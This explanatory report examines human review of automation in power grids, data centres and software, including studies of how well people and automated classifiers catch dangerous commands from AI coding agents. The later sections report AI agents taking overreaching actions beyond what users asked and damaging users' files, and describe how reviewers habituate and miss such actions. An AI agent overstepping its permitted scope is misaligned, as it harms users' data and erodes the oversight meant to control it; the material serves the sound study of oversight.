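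The wiki incident is informative even if Amazon's version is entirely correct, because a person had the chance to reject the AI's advice before it affected the live system and followed it anyway. This may have been automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends, but an engineer who read the outdated wiki directly could have made the same mistake.

### What surveys of software teams found

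DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. It asks how often their teams release changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of changes cause a failure that needs fixing.

In *Accelerate*, a book based on more than 23,000 survey responses, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) reported that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee released less often, took longer to deliver changes and were slower to restore service. Their share of failed changes was no lower. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no measurable difference.

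DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with a formal external approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest of its four performance groups. It again found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. The groups were based on both speed and reliability, so these organisations did not necessarily have 2.6 times as many failures.

Approval could plausibly slow teams without making them safer. If a committee meets once a month, engineers save up their changes and release them together. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault. A release with one change fails 2% of the time, but a release with 20 fails about 33% of the time. Batching doesn't alter the number of faulty changes, but when a release of 20 fails, engineers have 20 possible causes to investigate instead of one. A reviewer outside the team may also know too little about the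 code to find the fault.

But the surveys can't establish that approval caused the poor results. A company that has had serious outages may create a committee in response. Banks and government agencies often have both old, fragile software and strict approval rules, and the software could be what slows them down. Each respondent also reports both the approval process and its results, usually from memory, and someone frustrated by a committee may judge both harshly. To separate these explanations, a company would have to randomly assign similar changes to external approval or peer review and record what happened.

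DORA's failure measure also counts a global outage the same as a minor bug. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and 100 of them fail. If a committee stops one of the failing changes, the failure rate falls from 10% to 9.9%, far too little for a survey to detect. The committee may still have been worth having if that change would have taken the whole company offline. This limitation matters especially for cascades, which are rare and do most of their damage in a few large events.

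More recent DORA surveys asked about AI. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery, a 1.5% fall in the amount delivered, and code review that was about 3% faster. The researchers suspected that AI helped people write more code, which went out in larger releases. In the 2025 survey, 90% of the nearly 5,000 respondents used AI at work. Greater use was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability. These are also correlations from self-reports. They give companies a reason to strengthen testing as they adopt AI, but do not show that requiring more approval would restore stability.

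### From software to pumps and power lines

Software teams can often do without prior approval because they can reverse a mistake. Suppose one change in 100 is harmful and a reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. If a harmful change costs $1,000 before the team rolls it back, review saves an average of $5 per change. If a harmful change instead bursts a water main and costs $1 million, review saves an average of $5,000 per change. A review that costs $50 is worthwhile only in the second case. DORA's findings come mostly from work that resembles the first case.

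A command can't restore a burst pipe or a burnt-out transformer, and a power station that has tripped may need hours to restart. Staged rollout is also harder on a grid, because its parts are not separate copies like the computers in a data centre. Operators can't change how one-tenth of a grid responds to frequency and use the rest as an unaffected comparison, since the whole grid shares the same frequency. A utility can still try new software at one pumping station or on a few hundred thermostats. But a new relay setting could pass every stage of a rollout if the disturbance that would expose its error doesn't occur during that time, as happened with Google's code.

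Faulty control software contributed to a power failure at a Google data centre in Britain in October 2026. The site normally had two electricity supplies, A and B, but a breaker on supply B was open for repairs. At 06:53 on 20 October, an underground cable fault cut off supply A. According to Google Cloud, the controller should have started the diesel generators, but it detected voltage on the far side of the open breaker, registered a healthy supply and left the generators off. The backup controller ran the same program and made the same error.

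The staff had only a few minutes of battery power. They tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked the transfer because of the same false reading. The batteries ran out before they could switch the site to a third supply. Power began to return about an hour after the cable failed, but most services weren't restored until early afternoon because storage devices needed time to recover from the sudden power loss. Meanwhile, work diverted from the failed data centre overloaded others in the region.

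In this case the staff understood that the automation was wrong and had an alternative, but the controller could override them and the batteries didn't last long enough for them to work around it. Review would have been more useful before the repairs, when someone could have tested whether the generators would start with one breaker open. Google now requires additional approval for configuration changes outside a data centre's standard design, and staff at the site practise the updated emergency procedure twice every shift.

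The software failures showed that restarting everything at once can cause a second failure. This also applies to power grids, even though they have no equivalent of rollback. Grid operators already reconnect neighbourhoods a few at a time after a blackout, because heaters and refrigerators that have been off for hours would otherwise all start together.

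## Control-room studies and experiments on human reviewers

Accident investigators mostly study operators when something has gone badly wrong. Other researchers have watched control rooms in normal operation or given volunteers simulated faults to handle, and their findings seem to conflict. Field studies describe skilled operators keeping a strained grid running, while experiments often find that people follow bad advice and miss faults that a machine didn't report. This may be because the operators in the field studies were running a system themselves, whereas most volunteers in the experiments were checking a machine that was usually right.

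### Inside California's grid control room

In 2001, during California's electricity crisis, Roe and Schulman began studying the control room of the California Independent System Operator with the researcher Michel van Eeten. Power was often scarce, and a new market had made supply hard to predict. Their case study covers about six years and takes up the first part of their book *High Reliability Management* (2008).

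They found that the way operators worked depended on how unpredictably the grid was changing and how many options the operators had for balancing supply and demand. Combining the two gives four modes:

| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| **Grid fairly steady** | Just-in-case: ample reserves cover most surprises | Just-this-way: operators impose one solution, such as emergency cuts in demand |
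| **Grid changing unpredictably** | Just-in-time: operators put together a solution as events unfold | Just-for-now: operators apply quick fixes and hope they last |

Just-for-now is the most precarious mode because each fix may use up an option that the next problem requires. For example, if two lines are near their limits and only one spare power station can relieve either of them, starting it for the first line leaves nothing for the second. Operators can leave this mode by declaring an emergency and ordering cuts in demand, which makes the grid more predictable but burdens customers.

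Roe and Schulman's central claim is that operators keep the grid up by improvising within these modes and switching between them soon enough. In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Schulman (2015) contrasts this with the classic high reliability organisation, which controls what enters the system and acts on prior analysis. Grid operators can't control the weather or the market, so they keep output steady by constantly changing how they produce it. They rely on experience as well as formal knowledge.

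An operator in the same control room gave the Los Angeles Times (2001) an example of that experience. At 9:50 one January morning, he looked at his screens and realised that the state would not have enough power. He was right, but his skill could not make up the shortfall, and Californians had rolling blackouts that day.

In a later book, *Reliability and Risk* (2016), Roe and Schulman studied infrastructures that depend on one another. They argue that a connection can matter little in normal operation and a great deal during a disruption, so a fixed map of dependencies is a poor guide to risk. Control-room staff manage many of these changes by contacting their counterparts elsewhere. For instance, a grid operator short of power might ask a water agency to postpone pumping, which works only while the agency has water in storage. Software that controls one infrastructure would need the same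 information about the other to make that request sensibly.

### When software took over part of the work

The California control room is also a rare case in which the same operators were observed before and after automation. In October 2004, the grid operator introduced a program that every five minutes chose the cheapest way to balance the grid. The program was intended partly to reduce the need for operators' judgement.

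Some of the program's early mistakes were obvious, such as one Schulman mentions, a dispatch of 5 million megawatts, about a hundred times the state's record demand. Later errors were harder to detect, and operators could no longer follow the reasoning behind some of the program's instructions. They worked around the program by entering load forecasts they knew were wrong. An operator who thought it would call for 200 MW too little could raise the forecast by 200 MW. The software's engineers studied these adjustments and used them to tune the program.

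The operators' judgement therefore improved software that was meant to replace some of that judgement. But the workaround meant that anyone who later read the forecasts would have found numbers nobody had believed. It also required operators who could still tell what the right dispatch would have been.

A larger project then automated the day-ahead market, with about 3,000 pricing points. The grid operator introduced the whole system at once, so it could not return one part to manual control while keeping the rest. Operators told the researchers that a change of a single megawatt, too small for them to notice, could now have large effects. They also complained that the software used every available megawatt and left them only the reserves to work with. In Perrow's terms, the optimisation had tightened the coupling. One operator said the control room had risen to the occasion, as the project's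 managers had predicted, but the system had needed too much attention for too long.

Schulman expects automation to improve reliability where there are few variables to control, conditions vary little, and both the response and the feedback have to be fast. The risks are greater when there are more variables, when conditions vary more, and when predicting the system takes experience. He suggests automating actions that are too urgent for human judgement and slowing some others enough for people to judge them. He also argues that making many small decisions quickly can be safer than making a few large ones, provided that signs of an error arrive before the next decisions build on it.

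These observations explain how operators work, but they can't establish how many blackouts the operators prevented, because the researchers had no comparable grid without such operators. Reserves, automatic controls or luck may have kept the power on instead. Much of the evidence against the new software comes from complaints made while people were still learning to use it, so some of those problems may have been temporary. The tools have also changed since then, as the grid operator has been modernising the control room. Phipps calls it a dynamic and automated environment in *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*.

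### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators might do worse after automation even if they were no less able. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to write down, which leaves operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, often the hardest ones. Operators also have to take over when the automation fails.

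Taking over from automation requires skills that come from regular practice. If a control room deals with 200 disturbances a year and software begins handling 190 of them, the operators lose 95% of their practice and are left with the other ten, probably the strangest ones. An operator who takes over suddenly must also work out what the plant has just done and what it is likely to do next, which someone who had been controlling it for hours would already know. The automation may also have been compensating for a growing fault, so that the instruments look normal until it can no longer compensate.

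Bainbridge argued that if designers use a computer because it can consider more factors more quickly than a person, a human reviewer cannot repeat its reasoning in the time available. The reviewer can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automation, which operators rarely have to override, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

She based her argument on earlier research and industrial experience rather than a new experiment. Her paper does not establish how large these effects are, or whether a well-designed display or regular simulator practice would remove them.

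### Complacency, automation bias and loss of awareness

Psychologists have since tested several of these ideas in the laboratory. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automatic system that corrected engine faults. The volunteers had to notice when the system failed to correct a fault. They detected about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines missed very few failures. Complacency in this sense means checking the automation too little while other work competes for attention.

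In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. Both groups watched the same gauges while doing other tasks. For events that the aid failed to report, the aided group responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the group that had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, participants followed the advice about 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges were reliable.

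The unaided group's 97% shows that the task was easy, and people failed at it when they had the aid. But the comparison doesn't show that the aid was harmful overall, because participants made these errors when it was wrong, and a reliable aid would usually be right.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied how people take over when an automated system fails. Volunteers made navigation decisions with an expert system whose role ranged from offering advice to deciding everything by itself. When the system failed, those who had been relying on it took longer to decide. The slower decisions were associated with a poorer understanding of what the information meant, although people still saw it. Leaving people more of the decision reduced the problem. Endsley and Kiris attributed the poorer understanding mainly to people passively following a problem instead of actively working through it.

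In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent automation bias, and working in a team did not remove it. A utility therefore can't assume that appointing experienced reviewers, or adding a second reviewer, will solve the problem.

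A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely to appear once a system moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Replacing an alarm display with a program that proposes a remedy for approval is the same kind of change.

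*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task and to reduce it when the AI was better. If this holds for grids, a reviewer who is worse than the software at judging its proposals may make decisions worse even when paying full attention.

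A reviewer can reject good proposals as well as bad ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, ten of which are bad. A reviewer who rejects half of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones will stop five bad actions and about 20 good ones, so four out of five rejections will be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether blocking a good action does more harm than allowing a bad one, and the answer may differ between an overloaded power line and a maintenance request.

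### Grid operators and their AI assistants

Few experiments have involved people who run grids. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested an early tool that recommended how to prepare for the loss of a line or transformer. They ran the test in a realistic replica of a control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). A neural network trained on simulated grid conditions checked each recommendation for new problems before the tool displayed it as text on a large monitor.

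The experiment had one participant, an expert who solved seven scenarios with the tool and the same seven without it. He was slower with the tool in four. In one scenario he took about twice as long with it, and in another about half as long. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.69). He had seen one scenario before and solved it from memory. Heart measurements suggested that his mental workload was higher with the tool in several scenarios. The tool was immature, at level 3 on a nine-point readiness scale.

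Wenskovitch and colleagues were mainly demonstrating how to run such tests, and one participant is too few to show whether AI helps operators in general. His results do make it plausible that advice can add to an operator's work. He had to understand both the grid and the recommendation, and the operations manual gave him only 15 minutes to correct a dangerously low voltage. Checking a recommendation for several minutes uses up a good part of that time.

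More recent evidence comes from TenneT, the Dutch grid company, and AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic. TenneT's control room uses GridOptions, a tool that identifies lines that may become overloaded in the next 24 hours and suggests ways to relieve them. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the tool leaves people in full control. It shows operators a set of plans with evidence for and against each, so they have to compare alternatives rather than accept or reject a single answer. Its designers hope this will make operators less likely to trust the tool too much or too little.

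*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, such as finding the overloaded equipment and the switching actions that would relieve it. Four completed every task without help, two needed help only near the end, and the other two needed it more often. Nobody failed a task, and the overall success score was 90%. The operators' trust in AI was moderate, averaging 69 out of 100.

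Three of the operators also rated their workload, all at practically zero. Viebahn and colleagues had picked two of the three because they had done especially well in the earlier tasks. The 90% score measures how easily people could use the software, and might have been just as high if the software's plans had been bad. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the AI never offered a poor solution during the test, and they suggest testing that next, along with more stressful conditions.

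Even if all eight operators had caught a bad recommendation, that would have been limited evidence. If each operator saw one bad recommendation and had a 20% chance of missing it, all eight would still catch theirs about 17% of the time.

For a follow-up, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they made decisions. When planning a day ahead, operators had plenty of time but uncertain forecasts, while in real time they knew the problem but had little time to solve it. Koster and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work differently in each case. A day ahead, the operator explores several possible futures with the AI. After an unexpected equipment failure, the operator picks the region and sets the limits, perhaps including a five-minute cap on the calculation, and the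 AI searches for a plan within them. This keeps the operator working on the problem instead of waiting for an answer to approve. The proposal is still a design, and the researchers did not measure whether it leads to better decisions.

AI4REALNET has prepared for broader tests. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a case in which a dispatcher receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the AI's confidence in it. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for another remedy. The paper also notes that missing or wrong data is common on real grids and that tiny changes in the input can mislead such models, so good tests would include both. By September 2025 the project had defined 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators, including measures of trust and workload, according to CORDIS's progress report, *AI for REAL-world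 NETwork operation*. The report describes the methods but gives no results from operators.

### How often people approve the actions of AI agents

Software developers provide far more data. Many now use AI agents, programs that write code and run commands on a computer. Developers often have to approve each command before it runs, dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's AI agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless and careful users would approve them too, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Users may also reject plans over taste rather than safety. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with an occasional proposal they can discuss than with a long series of technical commands.

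To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 13.6% of cases. An automated check, using a separate AI classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures make it possible to work out how the two overlapped:

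| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The automated check alone stopped 937 commands and missed 116. Requiring a human reviewer's approval as well would have stopped 943, only six more. If the reviewers and the software had made their mistakes independently, the reviewers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that were hard for the software to catch were apparently hard for people too.

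Testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check's performance did not decline.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, since it had decided to make automated checking the default for most subscribers from August 2026. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data might do better. A complete comparison also requires the number of harmless commands that the testers and the automated check would each have blocked, since a check that stopped everything would score 100%. In records of real use, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, these figures cover only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and users had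 chosen their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

People did considerably better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve or reject every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Participants who used an automatic permission mode approved 46% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the rules referred back to them. Because the rules determined which actions this group saw, the 67% is not evidence that writing rules made people careless. But in an analysis of the first 94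 eligible participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than reviewing every action did.

Reviewers of AI-written code seem to become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who regularly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The approval rates look low beside Anthropic's 97% because a review can also consist only of comments.

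Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. The typical size of the code changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. All four main agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, it would have been sensible to approve more of it with fewer comments. About 28% of reviewers became less likely to approve the agents' code.

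Some users avoid review altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. For example, a user might approve a routine-looking installation script without seeing that it could run anything hidden inside. Such unclear requests are a design fault that more attentive users couldn't fully correct. All the reports involved damage, so they can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

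Frequent approval is also a poor measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A year of approvals may therefore not show an organisation that review was unnecessary, since reviewers might not have checked what they approved.

### Running a system and checking one

If the difference between running a system and checking it explains the conflict, the same people should perform worse when they switch from running to checking. Endsley and Kiris found this in the laboratory. The California operators reported something similar. They stayed in the same control room when their dispatch software arrived, but lost track of why the grid was behaving as it did. Neither study is conclusive for grids, because the experiment used volunteers on a simple task and the California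 study had no control room still using the old system to compare with.

People should also catch more errors when errors are common. Consistent with this, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's volunteers were more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing. The two experiments on AI agents also fit this pattern. In the overreach experiment, participants who were asked to approve every action each faced seven bad actions and stopped 60% of them, while Anthropic's testers each faced one bad action, and 13.6% of them stopped it. The tasks and participants also differed, so rarity may account for only part of the gap.

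If people relax as errors become rarer, laboratory experiments with frequent errors may underestimate how often reviewers would miss the errors of a good tool. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medicine, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The researchers needed enough errors to measure over-reliance, but not so many that people would stop trusting the system. A grid tool that was wrong a quarter of the time would never be used in a control room.

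The conflict may have other explanations. Field researchers watched professionals, while many experiments use students or recent graduates. The 92 participants in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of alarms and AI support in a simulated chemical plant, had an average age of 25. Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts too. But experts may still have advantages in an unfamiliar emergency, which a test of monitoring wouldn't show. The two kinds of research also measure different things. Experimenters count the errors people miss and rarely give them a chance to improvise, while Roe and Schulman recorded how operators coped without counting missed errors.

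None of the studies with grid operators deliberately gave them bad advice, so the explanation has not been tested directly where it matters most. A suitable experiment would have the same operators solve problems themselves in some simulator sessions and, in others, review software's proposals, which would occasionally be wrong. If software made one proposal every five minutes and 1% were wrong, an operator would see about one wrong proposal in an eight-hour shift. Reliably distinguishing a reviewer who catches 50% of errors from one who catches 70% requires about 93 errors under each arrangement. Each operator in a team of eight would therefore need to spend about 12 full shifts in the simulator under each arrangement.

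## Safeguards and legal rules that replace or require human review

If reviewers miss rare errors and a fast cascade leaves them no time to act, something else has to limit the damage. Engineers have long used automatic safeguards that work without human approval. Most laws and guidance on AI instead require that a person be able to oversee the system, but they often don't specify how quickly that person must respond.

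### Automatic load shedding

When a large power station fails, the remaining generators at first cover the shortfall with energy from their own spinning rotors. The rotors slow down, and the grid's frequency falls. Before other power stations start to help, the frequency changes at a rate of

df/dt = −f₀ΔP/(2H),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall as a share of the generation running, and H, in seconds, measures the energy stored in the rotors. If H is 4 seconds and a 60 Hz grid loses 10% of its generation, the frequency falls by 0.75 Hz per second. It takes two-thirds of a second to reach 59.5 Hz, the level at which relays in most of North America start to cut off customers.

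This under-frequency load shedding works in steps. Suppose relays disconnect 7% of demand at 59.5 Hz and another 7% at 59.3 Hz. The first step reduces the 10% shortfall to 3%, so the frequency falls more slowly. If it still reaches 59.3 Hz, the second step turns the shortfall into a 4% surplus, which power stations can remove by reducing their output. Each relay measures the frequency locally, so the scheme works even if the control room loses communications.

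Load shedding can also make a shortage worse. At midday, a neighbourhood with many rooftop solar panels may be sending power to the grid, so disconnecting the neighbourhood removes generation. Power stations may also disconnect as the frequency falls. This happened in western Europe in 2006 and is one reason relays there cut off almost twice as much demand as the initial shortage. Cutting demand is the wrong remedy for high voltage, as in Spain in 2025.

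In its yearly assessment of the North American grid, NERC (2025) analysed 145 disturbances from 2024. None triggered the first step of load shedding, and the closest, in the western grid, came within 0.334 Hz of doing so. Over five years, no disturbance caused a greater loss of generation than planners design each grid to withstand. This is good evidence that ordinary reserves work, but little evidence about whether the load-shedding relays do, because none of the 2024 disturbances triggered them.

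Operators order load shedding themselves in slower emergencies. NERC counted 70.5 hours of this in 2021 (all during the February freeze), 56.5 hours in 2022, none in 2023, and 26 minutes in 2024. That year, operators declared the most serious level of energy emergency 21 times but cut off customers in only one of those cases.

### Remedial action schemes and islanding

A remedial action scheme is pre-programmed switching for a particular fault. In the earlier example of three lines supplying a city, such a scheme could cut 40 MW of demand as soon as one line tripped, which would keep the other two in service. The operator can then send 240 MW over the lines instead of the 200 MW that would be safe without the scheme, so the owner gains 40 MW of capacity without building anything.

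The city now depends on the scheme. If one line fails and the scheme does not act, the remaining lines trip and everyone loses power, which a single failure could not have caused at 200 MW. Perrow's warning that backups encourage people to take risks applies here. A false signal could also cut off 40 MW of customers while all three lines are working, and separately designed schemes could interfere with each other.

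American rules require people to review a scheme before and after it acts. Under the NERC standard PRC-012, the regional reliability coordinator reviews a scheme's design before it enters service, planners evaluate it again at least every five years, and its owner analyses each operation. These reviewers have months to consider an action that will take a fraction of a second, but they can still overlook a fault that nobody thought to include.

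Islanding deliberately splits a grid so that a disturbance on one side cannot bring down the other. Relays open the lines along a chosen boundary, typically when generators on the two sides start to fall out of step. Each island must then balance its own supply and demand, so one with 1,000 MW of generation and 1,300 MW of demand must shed 300 MW within seconds. The best boundary depends on how power is flowing at the time, so a boundary that engineers chose years earlier may leave an island with far too little generation.

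San Diego's island failed in 2011, while both parts of the European grid survived their unplanned split in 2021. The outcomes differed largely because San Diego's island had too little generation. Splits on this scale are too rare to give a useful failure rate.

### Limits on controllers, and interlocks

Limiting how fast a controller may act can give a reviewer time to intervene. If a controller may change output by no more than 50 MW a minute, a mistaken order to remove 500 MW takes ten minutes to carry out, and an operator who notices after two minutes can stop it with 400 MW still running. The limit also delays correct actions. If a 500 MW power station fails, the controller needs ten minutes to replace its output. Engineers can exempt emergency responses from the limit, but then a false emergency can produce a fast, wrong action.

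Limiting the size of each step does not limit the total change. A pump controller that may change speed by one percentage point every ten seconds can still slow a pump from 100% to 40% in ten minutes. A second limit, on how much the controller may change the speed in total before somebody confirms it, would prevent this. The evidence for such limits comes mainly from physics and from simulations like RAND's electricity game.

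An interlock blocks a dangerous combination of actions. In a substation, a switch called a disconnector isolates equipment but cannot safely interrupt a heavy current, so the interlock keeps it closed until a circuit breaker has opened. A traditional interlock has its own sensors and wiring, so a fault in the control software does not disable it. The device that checks for conflicting green lights at a junction works on the same principle.

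AI developers are trying to build similar checks into their software. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026) describes a demonstration by the software company GlobalLogic in which an operator told an AI system to open a disconnector in a simulated substation. The system rejected the command because the circuit breaker was still closed. It had extracted that rule from the utility's operating procedure, without an engineer programming it.

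Software that checks its own orders against written procedures could enforce many rules that now exist only on paper, but it is a weaker safeguard than a separate interlock. If the software misread the procedure or the position of the breaker, it could both give a dangerous order and approve it. One successful refusal in a vendor's demonstration does not show how many rules the software missed.

Interlocks can also block the right action, as the controller at Google's British data centre did in October 2026. A manual override would have helped the staff there, but an override also lets a mistaken operator defeat the interlock.

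### How often protection equipment gets it wrong

North American utilities have to report each time their protection equipment fails to act, acts too slowly or acts when it should not. These are misoperations. As ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains, NERC calculates the rate by dividing the number of misoperations by the total number of protection system operations. NERC's counts give the following rates:

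| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The misoperation rate for 2024 was significantly lower than in the previous four years, and newer regional figures suggest that the improvement has lasted. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a western-grid rate of 4.55% for 2024, the lowest in five years, and WECC recorded 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025. In the region that includes much of the Midwest, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, and Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, expected a similar figure for 2025.

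The north-eastern region had a much higher rate in 2024, about 12%. NERC partly blames flooding and repeated misoperations of equipment that owners had not yet repaired. It also notes that one company changed what it reported and that there were fewer operations overall. Around half of the region's misoperations happen when there is no fault on the grid. In a year with fewer storms, relays have fewer real faults to clear, so the rate can rise even if the equipment works as well as before.

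Most relay operations deal with ordinary faults, so the 5.6% rate does not give the chance that a relay will fail during a cascade. A cascade creates conditions that engineers may not have considered when they chose the settings. In Ohio in 2003, the relay that disconnected the Sammis–Star line operated as set, but the disconnection still spread the blackout.

According to NERC's *M-9 Protection System Misoperations*, nearly all major failures not caused by severe weather include relays or automatic controls that misoperated and helped the failure spread. In 2024, 34 of the 60 transmission events that met NERC's criteria for analysis involved at least one misoperation. But utilities reported 1,085 misoperations that year, so the great majority probably caused no wider failure.

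NERC classes 43% of the misoperations in 2024 as related to human performance. Incorrect settings accounted for 26% of all misoperations, equipment that staff had left in the wrong state for 9%, and design and logic errors for 4% each. If a second engineer had caught half of the incorrect settings, there would have been about 140 fewer misoperations. NERC recommends thorough peer review of engineering work. In the south-east, where utilities have been studying their settings process, misoperations from human error fell by 34% in 2024, but NERC considers it too soon to credit that work.

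NERC also counts failures of the control-room software that operators need for supervision. In 2024, control rooms completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid 27 times. One cause was an expired software licence for the link between two control centres. The failures NERC counted from 2020 to 2024, including partial ones, lasted an average of 77 minutes. None of the failures in 2024 caused any loss of generation, transmission lines or customer demand.

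Control rooms lost much of their view of the grid for an hour or more, but the grid was not harmed. Operators may have had backup tools, and the relays kept working. The main reason there was no harm may be that nothing else went wrong, unlike in Ohio in 2003.

### Rules based on the time available

In safety analyses, nuclear engineers assume that operators do nothing to help during the first minutes after a fault, often 10 to 30 minutes. In Germany the usual period is 30 minutes. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times for diagnosis and adds time for each control the operator has to use. If the reactor needs a response sooner, its designers have to automate the response or change the reactor so that a later response is safe.

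Operators may still act during this period, so the rule does not prevent harmful interventions such as the Three Mile Island crew's decision to cut back the pumps. But it keeps designers from relying on operators to understand an accident in two minutes.

American grid rules also set deadlines for people to act. Violating an interconnection reliability operating limit could lead to a cascade, so each limit has a deadline, of at most 30 minutes, for operators to bring the grid back within it. In the eastern and Québec grids, NERC counted one violation longer than ten minutes in 2024, compared with a five-year average of 12. None lasted longer than 20 minutes.

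This is rare evidence that control rooms usually correct dangerous conditions in time, although the figures do not separate the operators' contribution from their software's. Thirty minutes would have been too long in Ohio in 2003, where operators had only 24 minutes after the third line failed. A fixed maximum protects the grid only if engineers set a shorter limit where the grid could fail sooner.

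US control-room operators also have a duty to shed load when necessary, without first asking a manager for permission. NERC's emergency standard requires plans for manual load shedding that staff can carry out in time to deal with the emergency. After the 2003 blackout, the US-Canada task force recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. An operator who expects to be punished for a needless blackout may wait too long for certainty before shedding load.

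The duty removes one layer of human approval but leaves the decision with a person. That is a good arrangement when the operator has several minutes and a clear view of the problem. Texas operators had both in 2021, but FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 lacked the clear view.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed binding law on human oversight of AI. It classifies a system as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. This definition probably covers a program that controls the pressure in a water main but not one that drafts maintenance reports.

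Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse its decisions, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

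The article does not require a person to approve every action. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that the Act allows fully automated operation, and that the oversight measures may include built-in limits that the system cannot override. A grid company could therefore comply by supervising the system and setting good limits on it. Traditional relays are mostly outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A learned controller that did a relay's job could fall within the Act.

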